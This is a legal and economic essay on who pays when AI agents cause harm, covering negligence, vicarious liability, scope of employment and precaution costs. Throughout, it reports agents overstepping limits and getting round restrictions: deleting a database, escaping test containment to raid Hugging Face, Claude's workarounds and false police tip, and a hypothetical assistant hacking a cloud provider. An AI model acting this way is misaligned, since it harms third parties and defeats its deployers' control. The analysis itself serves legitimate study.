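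Graduated approval is also more realistic than asking people to check everything. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who override a system's warnings too often stop paying attention to the ones that matter. He would slightly relax the standard of care for people who supervise repetitive work, but it might be better to send them fewer requests, so that a request to shut down refrigeration stands out.

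None of this guidance binds a court in a negligence case, but a judge or jury could treat it as evidence of what a careful business would have known and done. The neighbour's lawyer would ask why an agent that was clearing orders could obtain an administrator credential when cyber agencies from five countries had warned against this kind of access. The firm could reply that the guidance is only advice and is very cautious.

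The firm would be less convincing if it argued that most businesses ignore the guidance. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, tugboat owners were liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. An industry's usual practice is relevant, but a whole industry can be careless. This matters for AI agents because many businesses are adopting them quickly and copying each other's practices.

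### Proving carelessness

The neighbour must also prove that the missing precaution would have saved the stock. If a reasonable manager who saw only what the agent reported would have approved the shutdown, the lack of an approval step made no difference. Herbosch raises a similar problem for any claim that a business should not have relied on an agent at all, since a person doing the job might have made the same mistake.

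The companies hold most of the evidence. The firm has the logs, and the supplier and developer have the test results. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could manage this as they manage other complicated disputes, but others thought AI agents were a unique case. Even a complete log might not show why the agent acted. An agent's written reasoning often looks like an explanation but may not accurately describe what produced the action. Herbosch would make keeping logs part of a deployer's duty of care, so a firm with no logs would find it hard to show that it had been diligent.

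Ramakrishnan proposes a more direct remedy. In an American trial, a claimant who has no evidence of carelessness normally loses before the jury considers the case. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, a claimant could reach the jury by proving that an AI model behaved in a clearly flawed way, even without an expert witness or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could then find the developer negligent but would not have to. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful.

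The idea comes from a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone's head, a jury can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Many American states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests defining an AI malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious legal wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or third parties. The shutdown fits the second definition better, since people would expect order-processing software not to interfere with the refrigeration.

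The rule exists partly because claimants may struggle to find independent experts. Many of the people who test advanced models used to work for the companies that build them, and still rely on those companies for access. One objection is that if claimants can win without investigating a company, the public will learn less about how it behaves. That matters, on this view, because embarrassing disclosures can deter companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay to inform the public. The early lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides also suggest that claimants will look for evidence anyway, since several allege that the company rushed its safety testing.

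Ramakrishnan designed this rule for developers, so a court should take care in applying it to deployers. When a model behaves very badly, the developer's training and testing are the first things to suspect, and a warehouse that bought a well-regarded product may not have contributed to the problem. But some malfunctions suggest that the deployer was at fault. An agent that was clearing orders did not need control over refrigeration, and the firm was responsible for its access. A court could therefore allow the inference against a deployer when the harm came through access that the task did not require. The firm could answer by showing that it had set a sensible limit and the agent had found a way around it.

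### When the loss is only money

Spoiled stock is damaged property, so the neighbour can recover its value and usually the profit lost with it. If the shutdown had forced the neighbour to close for a day without damaging anything, the claim would probably fail, because negligence law generally does not compensate a stranger for purely financial loss.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with two well-known American cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and a business that had contracted to use the ship could not recover its losses from the dock. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit of a borrower's accounts but could not sue the accountants for negligence because it had no special relationship with them. Courts worry that without such a limit, one mistake could lead to claims from an almost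 unlimited number of people.

The limit produces odd results for AI. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Under the usual rule, the developer owed the stranger no duty of care, even if it never tested the model for dishonesty. Ramakrishnan admits that vicarious liability would handle this case better than negligence law now does, and proposes a new duty for developers. They would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

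One of the precedents Ramakrishnan cites may fit deployers even better. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known of the risk of fraud from the employee's past behaviour. A business that kept using an AI agent after catching it lying to customers would be in a similar position. The main difference is that a court would have to accept supervising software as equivalent to supervising an employee.

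This would not help someone whose bookings an AI agent cancelled by mistake. The employee model would not help much either, because a human clerk who made the same mistake would usually owe a stranger no duty to prevent financial loss.

### The Singapore group's test case

IMDA's working group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to check with her before doing anything sensitive. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted her, but it decides that she is asleep and that the class may fill up, so it hacks into the cloud provider's servers. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' data, and some of them become victims of identity theft.

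The group found possible difficulties with almost every part of a negligence claim. The company that supplied the assistant might not have a close enough relationship with the cloud provider to owe it a duty, since that could mean owing a duty to the whole world. It was unclear how closely an ordinary user should watch an agent that can do almost anything. Hacking was such an extreme way to book a class that a court might consider the losses too remote. The group thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care and the incident had happened anyway.

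Despite this, a majority of the group believed that existing common law, including contract and negligence, could deal with many cases, though courts might need to adapt it. The group gave no vote count and warned that claimants would face serious practical difficulties in proving their cases. Its members included academics and lawyers in private practice, but also employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would generally do better under fault-based rules. The group's paper does not represent those companies' positions.

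Members disagreed about strict liability. Supporters thought it would spare victims a complicated argument over fault and encourage companies to build better safeguards. Under one version, a single company would compensate the victim and then recover money from the other companies. Opponents worried about unlimited liability, because an agent's mistakes can spread much further than a defective appliance's. They also objected that strict liability would treat a company that had invested in testing the same as one that had not. Others replied that even a responsible company knows agents are unpredictable when it decides to use them.

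The group discussed compromises such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping damages, or covering only people within one or two steps of the agent, but did not choose between them. It also left open who should pay when an agent causes an unforeseeable loss despite everyone's precautions, though it suggested that the answer might depend partly on who benefits from the agent and how clearly its makers explained its limits. Ordinary negligence law already makes the neighbour pay for such a loss at the warehouse.

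### What courts and lawmakers have done

So far, courts have dealt mainly with what AI systems told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required them to apply before flying. Air Canada blamed the chatbot and also argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts.

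Herbosch classifies *Moffatt* as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone entitled to rely on it. The airline was therefore liable for its own failure to take care over what it told customers, and the tribunal did not treat the chatbot as an employee. Moffatt was a customer, so the airline was liable even though the loss was purely financial. The neighbour has no such relationship with the warehouse firm, so the case helps mainly by showing that a tribunal may readily reject a business's attempt to blame its software.

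In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the information themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). The ruling therefore rests on Google's responsibility for its own statements, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. This theory is hard to extend to an agent that turns off a refrigeration unit, because the agent has not made a statement on anyone's behalf.

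Schneier, a security expert, goes further and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that businesses cannot escape liability by replacing people with software. Neither ruling adopted this view, which is close to the argument for the employee model.

California's AB 316, now in force, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Business groups had worried that an earlier version of the bill might exclude that evidence, but the final text explicitly allows it.

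AB 316 does not create a new kind of liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case, and it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence the bill would prohibit. In a negligence case, the court still judges the defendant's own conduct. The warehouse firm could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution, because that denies carelessness. It could also blame the supplier, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the shutdown.

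In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have kept liability based on fault but shifted some of the burden of proof from victims to companies. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Herbosch thinks a change of this kind would at least encourage developers and deployers to keep good logs.

A new product liability directive, which the Commission proposed at the same time, did become law. According to IMDA's paper, it covers defects in AI systems put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but a victim still has to prove a defect. It falls mainly on manufacturers, which would usually mean the agent's supplier or developer, not a business that merely uses the agent. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for business. A neighbouring company with $2 million of spoiled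 stock would still have to rely on national law, and would usually have to prove fault.

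## When the agent departs from its instructions

Suppose the warehouse firm had told its agent in writing never to operate equipment, and the agent shut off the refrigeration anyway. The firm would argue that it isn't responsible for something it expressly forbade. Employers have made this argument about their workers for nearly two centuries, and it sometimes succeeds, but a written order alone is rarely enough.

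### Detours, frolics and forbidden methods

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge told a jury that a master must pay if a servant causes an accident on a detour while doing the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". Courts still use the terms "detour" and "frolic". Hyperdimensional's blog post *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a furniture mover who hits a car while stopping to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself. Most courts would probably treat such a short stop as a detour, but would treat a drive to the coast for the afternoon as a frolic.

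An employee who does the job in a forbidden way is usually still doing the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company was liable because the driver was still doing its work. Mr Justice Willes added that a master could not escape liability by giving a servant secret instructions.

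An employer can, however, forbid a whole kind of work. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor moved a bus although conductors were not allowed to drive, and someone was hurt. The employer was not liable. In 1914, Lord Dunedin had distinguished prohibitions that limit the "sphere" of a person's employment from those that only govern conduct within it. A court could read the warehouse firm's order as placing equipment outside the agent's job, or only as telling the agent to clear the orders without touching the equipment.

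Courts are more reluctant to hold employers liable for deliberate wrongs. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) explains that under the older American test, in the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an employee's use of force was within the scope of employment only if it was "not unexpectable" by the employer. For example, a nightclub can expect that its bouncers will occasionally hit someone. In California, sexual assaults can fall within the scope of employment, but courts have rarely found that they do, according to case notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3722. Scope of Employment*.

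The leading English case on deliberate wrongs by office staff is *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). The supermarket gave an internal auditor its payroll data to pass to its external auditors. He also published the data online because he had a grudge over a disciplinary matter. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable. His job gave him the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

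### Purpose, connection and risk

American courts have mostly asked whether the employee meant to serve the employer. Under the 1958 *Restatement (Second)*, the conduct had to be the kind of work the employee was hired to do, roughly within the authorized time and place, and at least partly intended to serve the employer. The 2006 *Restatement (Third)* merged this and several related sections into the simpler test in § 7.07, according to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008). The employee's purpose still often decides the case. In 2023 a Maine trial judge found a company not liable because its employee's conduct was "not actuated by a purpose to serve" it, and thought the 1958 and 2006 tests would give the same result.

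An AI agent has no private purposes, so if only private purposes can take an act outside the job, everything the agent does is part of the job. A test that requires the worker to intend to benefit the employer would put all of the agent's acts outside the job, at least if one doubts that software intends anything. The broader conclusion is better, because it would be absurd to say that an agent clearing a firm's orders is not doing the firm's work.

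In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, an employee on a work trip hit a motorcyclist while driving back from a restaurant. The Arizona Supreme Court held that an act falls outside the job if the employee is acting independently, in a way that neither serves the employer nor comes under its right of control. The employer had no control over the employee's dinner, but a deployer can normally stop its agent at any time, so very little that the agent does would count as independent under this test.

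Yao disagrees, and treats an agent's abandonment of its assigned goal ("autonomous drift") as a "computational frolic" for which the developer is responsible and the user is not. This is reasonable when the user is a consumer with no control over the product, but less convincing when the user is a business that sets the agent's permissions. An employer escapes liability for a frolic largely because employees have lives of their own, which the employer neither controls nor profits from. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, which has no life outside its work and which its deployer chose to leave running.

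An agent that an intruder has taken over looks more like an employee on a frolic, since it is serving someone else. But an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email is much like a clerk who pays a fraudster's fake invoice, because the clerk is still doing the job.

The English close-connection test is easier to apply to software because a judge can compare the harmful act with the assigned task. But motive can matter under this test too, as it did in *Morrison*. Without a motive to consider, a court would have to decide how much weight to give the task and how much to give the access that came with it.

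The test in *Bushey*, the case of the drunk seaman, is whether the accident was characteristic of the enterprise, so motive hardly matters. The court said that the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because the ship's work created no special risk there. This test probably suits AI agents best, since a court only needs to know how agents tend to go wrong. An agent's failure may look like a freak event the first time but a known risk of the business by the tenth, so the test becomes more demanding over time.

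### Three incidents from 2026

PocketOS deployed the coding agent that deleted its database in April, though Railway eventually recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that when PocketOS's founder asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to guess and said that it had guessed. That instruction concerned how to do the job, much like the bus company's ban on racing. The deletion was a disastrous attempt to get past an obstacle in a routine task, and the same act by a human engineer would almost certainly have been within the scope of employment. Even so, a stranger who lost a rental booking might not be compensated, because the loss would be purely financial.

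In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, since it was testing its own models. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured hacking ability, so the company had deliberately left off safeguards it uses in its products. It ran the test in an isolated environment, but the models got out and took test answers from Hugging Face's live database. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

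If a court treated the models as employees, the break-in would probably count as part of the job. They were trying to complete an assigned hacking test, and any such test carries some risk that the wrong target gets hacked. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that the law would be clear if a person had done this. That is true of the person's own liability, but the employer's would be less certain. A human tester who broke into another company to win a bonus might be pursuing a private interest, and a court could compare that with *Morrison*. OpenAI would lack that defence because the models had no bonus to win.

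Anthropic was likewise both developer and deployer in the incidents it disclosed on 9 October, which occurred during tests and internal use of its Claude models. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude's actions included submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data, and that the real-world impact was minimal. In one test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in their records, already marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it in October.

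Filling in a form on a webpage was the sort of task Anthropic had assigned, so the tip would fall within the scope of employment on any of these tests. A negligence claim would still fail without damage. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Deployers will find it hard to argue that such conduct is not characteristic of AI agents now that a leading developer has named it.

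### Prompt, task or access

A human employee has a job description and a general understanding of the job. For an AI agent, a court could look at the written instructions, the task, or the access the deployer gave it.

Hyperdimensional proposes making users responsible for an agent's actions unless the agent "wildly violates" the scope set by the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's own prompts. The post presents this as speculative and predicts that courts would refine it case by case. The proposal's main advantage is that a business could know in advance what it was taking responsibility for.

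But the people who write these documents are the ones who might have to pay damages. A deployer can add "never damage property or harm anyone" to a prompt in a few seconds. If the prompt sets the scope, almost any serious accident becomes a wild violation, and the deployer has disclaimed liability without doing much to reduce the risk. The victim may never have seen the prompt. Hyperdimensional suggests that the developer might be liable instead, but a developer can write a cautious user agreement just as easily. Willes's objection to secret instructions applies to both the prompt and the user agreement.

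The Philadelphia tip shows how arbitrary the results could be. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, buy things, give out personal data, or open or use accounts, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". If Anthropic had also prohibited form submissions, the tip would have been outside the scope, although the model could still have reached the same form.

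That extra line might have prevented the tip. Deployers already benefit from writing careful instructions, because better instructions should mean fewer accidents and a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable care. Those benefits are not enough reason to excuse a deployer when the agent ignores an instruction.

Instructions can also describe the agent's situation incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the real internet. A scope based on those instructions would exclude every real system the model could reach.

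Judging an agent's authority by its task as well as its instructions avoids some of these problems. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that agency law never expects instructions to be complete. An agent also has implied authority to do what it "reasonably understands" the task to require. A human agent told to send a document overnight can choose the courier, but if the limit is $100 and they spend $150, they may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. Software cannot pay the $50, so someone else has to bear the loss.

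But authority is narrower than scope of employment. The omnibus driver had no authority to obstruct his rival, but he was still doing his job. A court should therefore ask whether the agent's act was a way of carrying out the task, however foolish or unauthorised. This test would cover the deletion at PocketOS and the intrusion at Hugging Face. It would work less well for an act with no visible connection to the task, such as an order-processing agent emailing the firm's customer list to a stranger.

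A test based on access would cover that case, because the firm had given the agent both the list and the means to send email. It would also give deployers a useful way to limit their liability. A bus company can only tell its conductors not to drive, but a deployer can remove an agent's access. Revoking the administrator credential does far more to put refrigeration outside the agent's job than a written ban on using it. Under this test, a deployer that wants to narrow the scope of the agent's job has to practise least privilege, giving the agent only the access its work requires.

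A court would have to decide what counts as access. PocketOS had created the token the agent used to manage internet domains and did not know it could also delete data, according to the founder's account in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Nobody had meant to give the agent this token. A rule that covered only deliberate permissions would reward a deployer for not finding out what its credentials could do. A better rule would count anything the agent could use without breaking through a working security control. This would be hard on a small company whose supplier failed to warn it, but the company could still bring a separate claim against the supplier.

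A rule based on access alone faces two objections. The first is that *Morrison* held that an opportunity to do harm does not make the harm part of the job. But the auditor in that case had abused his access for private reasons, which an AI agent cannot do. The second, more serious objection is that the rule would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had not given its models access to Hugging Face, even though the intrusion happened because OpenAI had told them to hack.

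The simplest solution is to treat an act as within scope if it was either a way of carrying out the task or a use of access that the deployer had left available. This very wide scope would exclude little beyond cases such as a stolen copy of the agent, or an agent that broke through adequate controls to do something unrelated to its work. Under the employee model, the deployer would still be liable only if the agent's conduct fell below the standard of a careful worker. Removing access would prevent many accidents connected with the task, but the deployer could still be liable for those that occurred.

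### Foreseeing the harm but not how it happens

Scope of employment matters only for vicarious liability. In an ordinary negligence claim, a deployer will argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still contest foreseeability.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the leading British case on the rule that a defendant need only foresee the type of harm. Workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable. By the same reasoning, the warehouse firm need not have foreseen exactly how the agent would reach the refrigeration if it could have foreseen that misuse of the credential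 might damage equipment or stock.

Liability depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt a minute or two later, burning a worker. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The warehouse's lawyer would describe the shutdown as an unprecedented failure of order-processing software, while the neighbour's lawyer would call it damage by a program with too much access. The neighbour's description is fairer because the danger came from the access.

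Yao discusses a broader argument, which he attributes to Lior, that someone who deploys an agent knowing it may behave unpredictably should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence. The reasoning is that anyone can predict that an AI system will sometimes fail, even though nobody can predict each particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide the blame between the developer, the deployer and the user.

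This objection is correct. A general warning that something may go wrong is also not enough to establish carelessness, because every accident would then count as negligence. But some precautions work without a more specific prediction. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended a 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those requested by software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The delay gives people time to undo a deletion, whatever caused it.

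The formula from *Carroll Towing* shows why such precautions can be worthwhile. Suppose that an agent could cause the $2 million loss in twenty different ways, each with a 0.05% chance per year, and that only one of them can happen in a given year. The total chance is 1%. Removing a credential would cost $2,000 a year and prevent sixteen of them. Considered separately, each one represents an expected loss of only $1,000, so it might seem reasonable to do nothing. But the precaution prevents all sixteen together:

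16 × 0.0005 × $2,000,000 = $16,000

The firm should therefore remove the credential even though it could not have listed most of the ways the agent might misuse it. A court can ask whether a precaution would have guarded against a broad class of accidents with only a modest burden, even without exact numbers.

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) counts against another argument a deployer might make, that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. Boys from a youth detention centre escaped at night while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, even though the boys had chosen to escape, because the supervisors were there to prevent such an escape. A company that isolates an agent because it might hack something has likewise foreseen the danger. OpenAI could still argue that its containment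 was reasonable, particularly since the models got through by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face could reply that a company that removes its usual safeguards needs stronger containment.

### Departures under the other models

If the supplier is an independent contractor, the warehouse firm is not normally liable for the supplier's mistakes, so it does not need to argue that the agent exceeded its instructions. The written ban could matter more in a claim against the supplier, because a product that ignores a customer's clear order not to operate equipment may have a defective design, or the supplier may have tested it carelessly.

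The contractor model would not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was testing models it had built itself. It might have helped Anthropic more in the four earlier hacking cases, because an outside partner had built the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic could have argued that any carelessness was the partner's, and a victim could have replied that Anthropic should have checked the connection before running its own models.

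Under a non-delegable duty, the deployer's liability depends mainly on whether the agent departed from its instructions while performing the function the deployer had undertaken to provide. Suppose a hospital tells a diagnostic agent to refer every doubtful scan to a radiologist, and the agent clears one by itself. If the developer's carelessness caused this, the hospital is liable to the patient, and its instruction is no defence. If the same agent deletes another clinic's records, the clinic cannot rely on the duty, because the clinic was never in the hospital's care.

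The table compares two versions of the warehouse case. In both, the firm had forbidden the agent to operate equipment, and a careful worker would have left the refrigeration on.

| Model | The firm left the credential within reach | The firm secured its systems, but the agent exploited an unknown flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Firm liable | Firm probably liable, if the shutdown was a way of clearing orders |
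| Supplier as contractor | Firm liable only for its own carelessness with the credential | Firm not liable; supplier liable if it was careless |
| Non-delegable duty | Firm probably owes the neighbour no such duty; liable to an injured employee if anyone responsible for the system was careless | The same, but the injured employee's claim fails if everyone was careful |
| Ordinary negligence | Firm probably liable | Firm probably not liable |

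The employee model is the harshest on a firm that secured its systems. A human worker who picked a lock to finish a job would usually still be acting within the scope of employment, and the employer could not avoid liability by proving that the lock was secure.

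## What each rule makes it worthwhile for a deployer to do

The models so far differ mainly in who pays after an accident, but the warehouse firm sets up its agent before one happens. If it wants to keep its costs down, it will compare the price of each precaution with the damages that precaution might save. Economists have analysed vicarious liability this way since the early 1980s, and most of their findings carry over to AI agents.

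### The economics of making an employer pay

*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) compares vicarious liability with a rule under which only the worker who caused the harm has to pay. The choice of rule often makes little difference. If the worker could pay any judgment in full and the two sides can easily agree on who bears the loss, they will probably reach the same bargain under either rule. A worker who might have to pay will ask for higher wages, and an employer in that position can ask the worker to reimburse it.

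The rule matters much more when the worker cannot pay. The employer and worker then gain, as a pair, from leaving liability with the worker. Their expected yearly gain is

probability of a judgment × (size of the judgment − what the worker can pay)

Sykes's analysis covers contractors as well as employees. Suppose the warehouse firm faces a 10% chance each year of a $2 million judgment. If its contractor is a supplier with $600,000 in assets, the two companies together save an average of $140,000 a year at the expense of victims. If its contractor is the software itself, which has no assets, the firm saves the full $200,000.

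Vicarious liability removes this saving, and according to Sykes it works best when the employer can easily observe how careful the worker is. The employer can then give orders and dismiss anyone who disobeys. If it can't observe this, it has to rely on bonuses and penalties that depend on whether an accident happens, and penalties have little effect on someone who is already broke. Vicarious liability could make such workers less careful, because employers might pay them less, leaving them with less to lose. Sykes thinks this effect is probably small.

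An AI agent has no wages, so that last problem disappears, and its deployer can easily observe it by keeping logs. The supplier is harder to observe. In a survey of this research, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) warns that liability is unlikely to reduce accidents when the party who pays cannot monitor the party who takes the risks. It may even increase them by giving the party who takes the risks less reason to be careful. A rule that made the warehouse pay for a supplier's mistakes should therefore leave the supplier liable too.

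Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, support the earlier criticisms of the contractor rule on economic grounds. They argue that the distinction between employees and contractors discourages businesses from exercising direct control, even where that would be an efficient way to prevent accidents, and encourages them to hire contractors who cannot pay damages.

### Eight ways to run the warehouse

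An example with hypothetical figures shows how much these incentives could matter. The figures are larger than those used earlier to illustrate the *Carroll Towing* formula because they cover every way the agent might harm outsiders.

Without precautions, the firm's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss to others. Least privilege costs $20,000 a year and halves that chance. Monitoring costs $30,000 and cuts the remaining chance by 40%. Human approval of risky actions costs $45,000 and halves the remaining chance. The last column shows the total cost to society, which is the firm's spending plus the expected loss to others.

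| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of the loss | Expected loss to others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Least privilege | $20,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Monitoring | $30,000 | 6% | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Approval | $45,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $145,000 |
| Least privilege and monitoring | $50,000 | 3% | $60,000 | **$110,000** |
| Least privilege and approval | $65,000 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $115,000 |
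| Monitoring and approval | $75,000 | 3% | $60,000 | $135,000 |
| All three | $95,000 | 1.5% | $30,000 | $125,000 |

Combining least privilege with monitoring costs society the least. Adding approval would prevent another $30,000 of expected losses but cost $45,000. The best combination therefore still leaves a 3% chance of disaster every year, and someone has to bear the loss if one happens.

### The firm's choice under each rule

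Assume that the firm cares only about its own costs, can pay any judgment, and always gets caught. It then makes the following choices.

| Rule | What the firm buys | Cost to the firm | Loss left with victims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full vicarious liability | Least privilege and monitoring | $110,000 | $0 | $110,000 |
| Plain contractor rule | Nothing | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
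| Non-delegable duty covering half the expected harm | Least privilege | $70,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| Negligence, if courts can verify both precautions | Least privilege and monitoring | $50,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Negligence, if courts can verify only least privilege | Least privilege | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

Under full vicarious liability, the firm's costs are the same as society's, so it picks the combination of precautions with the lowest total cost to society. No judge has to decide which precautions were sensible. This result assumes that a careful worker would have avoided every loss. The employee model excuses the firm when the agent did only what a careful worker might have done, so in practice the firm would pay for somewhat less than all the losses.

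The plain contractor rule gives the firm no reason to spend anything on precautions, but most businesses would take some to protect their own property. If monitoring would save the firm $40,000 a year in damage to its own stock, the firm would pay $30,000 for it. The neighbour would also benefit, because the chance of an outside loss would fall to 6%.

Now suppose a court would treat monitoring as control and hold the firm liable for the remaining losses. If the firm monitored, it would pay $30,000, save $40,000 and expect to owe $120,000 in damages. Adding least privilege would reduce its net cost from $110,000 to $70,000, but turning off monitoring would reduce it to zero. This is a worst case, since the American retained-control rule does not apply to a hirer who only inspects the work. But a firm that is unsure whether a court would treat its monitoring as control might still choose not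 to monitor.

The non-delegable duty might protect the firm's employees and storage customers, but probably not the business next door. If the people owed the duty suffer half the expected harm, monitoring costs the firm $30,000 and saves it only $20,000 in damages once least privilege is in place. In this example, the firm buys least privilege if liable for more than 20% of the harm, and adds monitoring only if liable for more than 75%. Under the employee model, the firm would likewise stop monitoring if courts excused more than a quarter of the agent's accidents.

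Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays no damages. If the court can tell whether the firm used both precautions, the firm will spend $50,000 on them, because using only least privilege would cost it $120,000 once damages are included. But courts may find it easier to check whether an agent could reach a credential on a given day than whether somebody competent was reading the alerts over many months. If the court can verify only least privilege, the firm gains nothing by spending on monitoring.

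A court can also set the standard of care too high. If it wrongly decided that reasonable care required all three precautions, the firm would spend $95,000 on them, because otherwise it would pay $110,000 in precautions and damages. The total cost to society would rise to $125,000.

These negligence results assume that a careless firm pays for every loss. Strictly, though, a claimant must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. A firm that used only least privilege would then owe just the $40,000 of expected losses that monitoring would have stopped. Its total cost would be $60,000, only $10,000 more than complying, so a small error in its estimates could lead it to skip monitoring.

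### How much depends on the figures

If a firm can pay, always gets caught and is liable for all the harm, it will choose the combination of precautions with the lowest total cost to society. A firm that is liable for nothing will buy only the precautions that benefit itself. Both results follow from the rules, whatever the figures are.

The cheapest combination depends on the figures, and a modest change in them could remove monitoring from it. If approval cost slightly less than $40,000 instead of $45,000, it would replace monitoring. If the agent's initial chance of causing the loss were below 7.5%, least privilege alone would be cheapest, and below 2% even that would cost more than it saved. A business that uses an agent to draft internal memos should probably not spend $50,000 a year on making it safer. Least privilege would stay in the cheapest combination at any price up to $45,000,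 more than twice its assumed price.

The example also assumes that each precaution removes a fixed share of the risk the others leave, but real precautions overlap. If monitoring mostly catches misused credentials, it will achieve little once least privilege has denied the agent access to those credentials. Alert fatigue can also make approval less effective.

Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the firm usually knows more about them than a judge does. This is a good argument for full liability, which leaves the comparison to the firm. Under negligence, a judge has to make the same comparison years later.

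### Records that help the other side

Full liability has a serious weakness that the tables don't show. It can discourage monitoring, because monitoring produces evidence as well as preventing accidents. Kraakman's survey describes a 1994 article by Jennifer Arlen, which showed that a vicariously liable firm may monitor too little, or not at all, if what it learns makes a court more likely to hold it liable. The survey also covers Chu and Qian (1995), which finds a similar problem where an employer is liable only if its employee was negligent. The employer often has the best evidence of that negligence and therefore has a strong reason to withhold it.

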